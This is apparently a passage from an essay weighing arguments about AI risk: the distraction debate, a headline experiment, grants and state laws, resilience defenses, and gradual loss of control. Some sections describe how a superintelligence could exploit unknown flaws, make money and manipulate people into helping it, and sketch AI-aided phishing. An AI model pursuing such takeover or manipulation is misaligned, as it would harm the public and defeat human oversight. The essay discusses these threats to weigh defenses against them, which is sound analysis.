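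They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They allow for some trade-offs. For example, a developer who worries about bias might spend money cleaning up training data, which a developer who worries about extinction might consider a waste. Overall, they find the argument's claims "largely unsupported".

Some of their evidence is weak. Google's embarrassment over its pictures is a single case, and "there is no evidence that it has" means little if few people have looked. One of them also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. But the critics are the ones claiming cause and effect, and most of them offered no evidence for it.

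The conclusion also concerns only the effects of talking about future risk. Bender and Hanna could be entirely right that such talk distracts from present harms, and the probability of catastrophe would be unchanged. Daily fire drills would distract a hospital's nurses from their patients, even though hospital fires do happen.

Calling something a distraction also implies that it matters less than whatever it draws attention from. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and turn to "actual risks". This wording assumes that the doomsday is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023) tests the distraction claim against several kinds of evidence but concludes by doubting that the question is important. The two sides would have little left to argue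 about if they agreed on how large and how likely each harm was.

### What five headlines do to people's worries

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

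Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

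The headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings as follows:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability of causing existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

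Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 were statistically significant.

The −0.42 result is the only one that favors the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the adjusted significance threshold (P = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on that study's +0.11, which is consistent with a slight fall but not with one of 0.42. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

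*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this study as evidence that fears about AI tend to reinforce each other. Patrick McKenzie suggests, in the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, that this is because someone who comes to believe AI is very powerful will expect it to do more damage of every kind, including the ordinary kinds. The +0.18 in the first study fits this explanation, though the third study found no clear effect.

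Warnings about extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than warnings about other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They find that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more.

The experiments have two important limits. Participants read a few headlines once, while the critics are complaining about years of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They could give both a 9, but a legislator has limited time, and hours spent on one bill can't be spent on another.

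### Grants and bills

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly counts the experiments as evidence that future risk does not distract individuals from current harms, but considers it an open question whether future risk draws away funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

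Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large supporters of groups that work on present harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

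This evidence stops in 2023, and foundations can take months to change their plans. It also can't show how much they would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. But it rules out the crudest version of the argument, that the money quickly moved elsewhere.

Legislation has changed since Swoboda and colleagues collected their evidence. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed a different one, SB 53, in September 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law that December. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Illinois then became the third state to pass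 one.

The three laws are a small part of what legislatures do about AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) sorts state AI bills by subject. Bills on the most advanced or general models made up 2.9 percent, those on AI safety 5.4 percent, those on employment 9.6 percent, and those on automated decisions and other high-risk uses 11.7 percent. Engine reports that legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and that at least a dozen became law. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes states turning to narrower bills on particular harms in health care, mental health and employment.

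The number of bills on a subject doesn't measure how much time legislators spend on it. One bitterly contested bill on catastrophe could take up more of a committee's year than twenty uncontroversial ones on hiring software. Some evidence also supports the critics. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald accepts this as a sign of crowding out, but a weak one, because international summits naturally choose problems that cross borders.

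Enthusiasm for AI, more than concern about future risk, may be drawing attention away from the present harms Bender and Hanna emphasize. *Regulating AI* (2026) examines what state committees on AI wrote about the technology. The committees raised mostly present risks, such as leaks of private data, overreliance and lost jobs, but discussed them in far less depth than AI's benefits.

People who work on present harms might still feel that they are losing. The journalist Garrison Lovely, McKenzie's guest on Complex Systems, says that news coverage of AI bias has grown since ChatGPT's release, but coverage of existential risk has grown more. If articles on bias rose from 100 a month to 200 while articles on extinction rose from 10 to 100, coverage of bias would double, but its share of the combined total would fall from 91 percent to 67 percent. Whether that counts as distraction depends on whether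 readers have a fixed amount of concern to divide between the two risks. The experiments suggest that they don't, but legislators' time is closer to fixed.

### Defenses that work against people and machines

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor put nearer problems first is that they want society to protect the specific things an attacker would target, whoever the attacker is. Their book applies this idea to virus laboratories, and their later essay extends it to software and email.

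A criminal can use AI to steal an employee's password. The AI searches social media for personal details, then writes a friendly email that mentions the employee's children and contains a link. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so training models to refuse such requests will either block honest customers or let criminals through. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on spam filters, browsers that warn about malicious websites, and training for staff. Those defenses were developed against human criminals, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

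The same reasoning applies to biological weapons. A terrorist who gets instructions from a chatbot or a library still needs materials and equipment, and suppliers can screen the orders. Software companies can use AI to find flaws in their own programs before attackers do. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers made models useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers would train their own models.

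Unlike the distraction argument, this proposal addresses catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these defenses would also protect people against an AI with the wrong goals, so they dispute the assumption that an AI that tried to take control would succeed. The defenses would be worth having even if Yudkowsky and Soares were right about everything else.

They call the broader strategy resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and a healthy free press. Most of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like. Others, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, would help if AI is a normal technology but, they admit, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend those measures,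 but cautiously and with preparations to change course.

The obvious objection is that a capable enough system would find a gap. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could exploit flaws that nobody knew about, make money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. Suppose that the software running a country's power grid and hospitals has 1,000 serious flaws, and that defenders have a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. The probability that they miss at least one is

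1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

and an attacker may need only one. If the attacker has to get through three separate layers like this, and the layers fail independently, the probability that all three have a gap falls to 25 percent. More layers would reduce it further. So the objection doesn't make the defenses pointless, but it does mean that very good ones can fail against an attacker able to find every remaining flaw.

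Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will use AI to search their own systems first, though this again assumes that the AI does what the defenders intend. Resilience also applies poorly to extinction. A city can rebuild after a flood, but nobody would be left to rebuild after extinction, so defenses against it have to work the first time.

Protecting laboratories and power grids also requires deciding which ones to protect. Swoboda and colleagues consider an argument for a similar strategy, which holds that people can avoid catastrophe by correcting ordinary human carelessness and malice, and so don't need to spend much on studying AI takeover. They reply that working out which kinds of carelessness matter most may require studying takeover scenarios. Likewise, a government that had never considered what a hostile AI would attack could easily protect the wrong sites.

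### Losing control a little at a time

Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's answer, in *Enlightenment Now*, to the fear of an all-powerful, tamperproof computer: "don't build one." Other critics add that people would have many chances to stop, for example before they automated the whole economy or gave machines control of weapons. This argument assumes that people will recognize those chances when they come.

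Some writers on AI risk, including Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit, describe how people could lose control gradually, without a moment when machines seize it. Imagine a bank whose software recommends which loans to approve. Its recommendations are good, so the loan officers stop questioning them, and the bank lets most of the officers go. Ten years later, nobody there can judge a loan without the software. Rival banks have done the same to stay competitive, and the regulator uses AI to inspect them all. Every decision made sense at the time, but people can no longer change the bank's direction without wrecking it. By then, the same thing may have happened in courts, newspapers and armies.

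Much of this could come from Doctorow's book. He returns several times to a study of doctors who routinely used AI to help interpret colonoscopies and became worse at doing it themselves. Software already sets the pace for his warehouse worker. In Doctorow's account, though, the machine still serves an employer, who could slow it down but chooses not to. In the gradual account, the employer eventually becomes a reverse centaur too, like a manager who follows the software's advice because he would have to explain himself to the board if he didn't.

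The gradual account also requires AI that works well enough for institutions to keep depending on it. If Doctorow is right that the technology is oversold, many companies that replace staff with AI will fail or hire people back. His view of the technology therefore counts against the gradual account, even though his political analysis supports it.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover, and "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it can't recover. If AI is a normal technology, they think slow harms such as inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than a takeover. But they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

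Bender and Hanna reject any link between existential risk and the harms AI is already causing, such as the one Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made around the time of the British summit. According to Wink, their reason is that the two fields "start from different premises", one from civil rights and the other from "fake scenarios". The fields did begin from different premises, but people with different premises can still want the same law.

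### Lovely's case for worrying about both

Lovely's *Obsolete* (June 2026) argues from the political left that present and future harms are both real. It opposes what Lovely calls the Obsoleting Project, the attempt by a few very rich companies to build machines that can replace human labor. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), opens with a software engineer whose colleagues now ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" He minds that nobody treats him as an authority anymore, not that Claude solves the problems.

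In an excerpt that Garrison Lovely posted online, the book traces present harms and possible catastrophes to the same causes: competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and a superintelligence that escapes control would both come from "organizations racing to deploy systems they don't really understand". Lovely shares Doctorow's view of the companies but takes the opposite view of the technology. He thinks AI is extremely powerful, which makes it worse that these companies are in charge of it.

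*Help me launch Obsolete*, Lovely's announcement of the book, also broadens the claim about training. Lovely expects that even if engineers learned to give a machine the goals they intended, unregulated companies would do this work only as far as it helped them compete, and governments would tolerate this because they feared foreign rivals.

The claim of a common cause is convincing for chatbots, which companies did release in a hurry. It is less convincing for the sepsis tool or the mistranslated greeting, where ordinary carelessness played a larger part than a race to replace humanity. Even harms with the same cause may need different remedies. A duty to report serious incidents could help with both present and future harms. Releasing models openly could spread power more widely, but it could also make a dangerous system impossible to recall.

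Lovely concludes that people should stop the Obsoleting Project. Stopping it would remove the danger of a takeover and much of the threat to jobs, but it would do little for people whom software misjudges when they apply for insurance or appear in court. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most such software uses decades-old statistical methods, so a ban on superintelligence would leave it in use.
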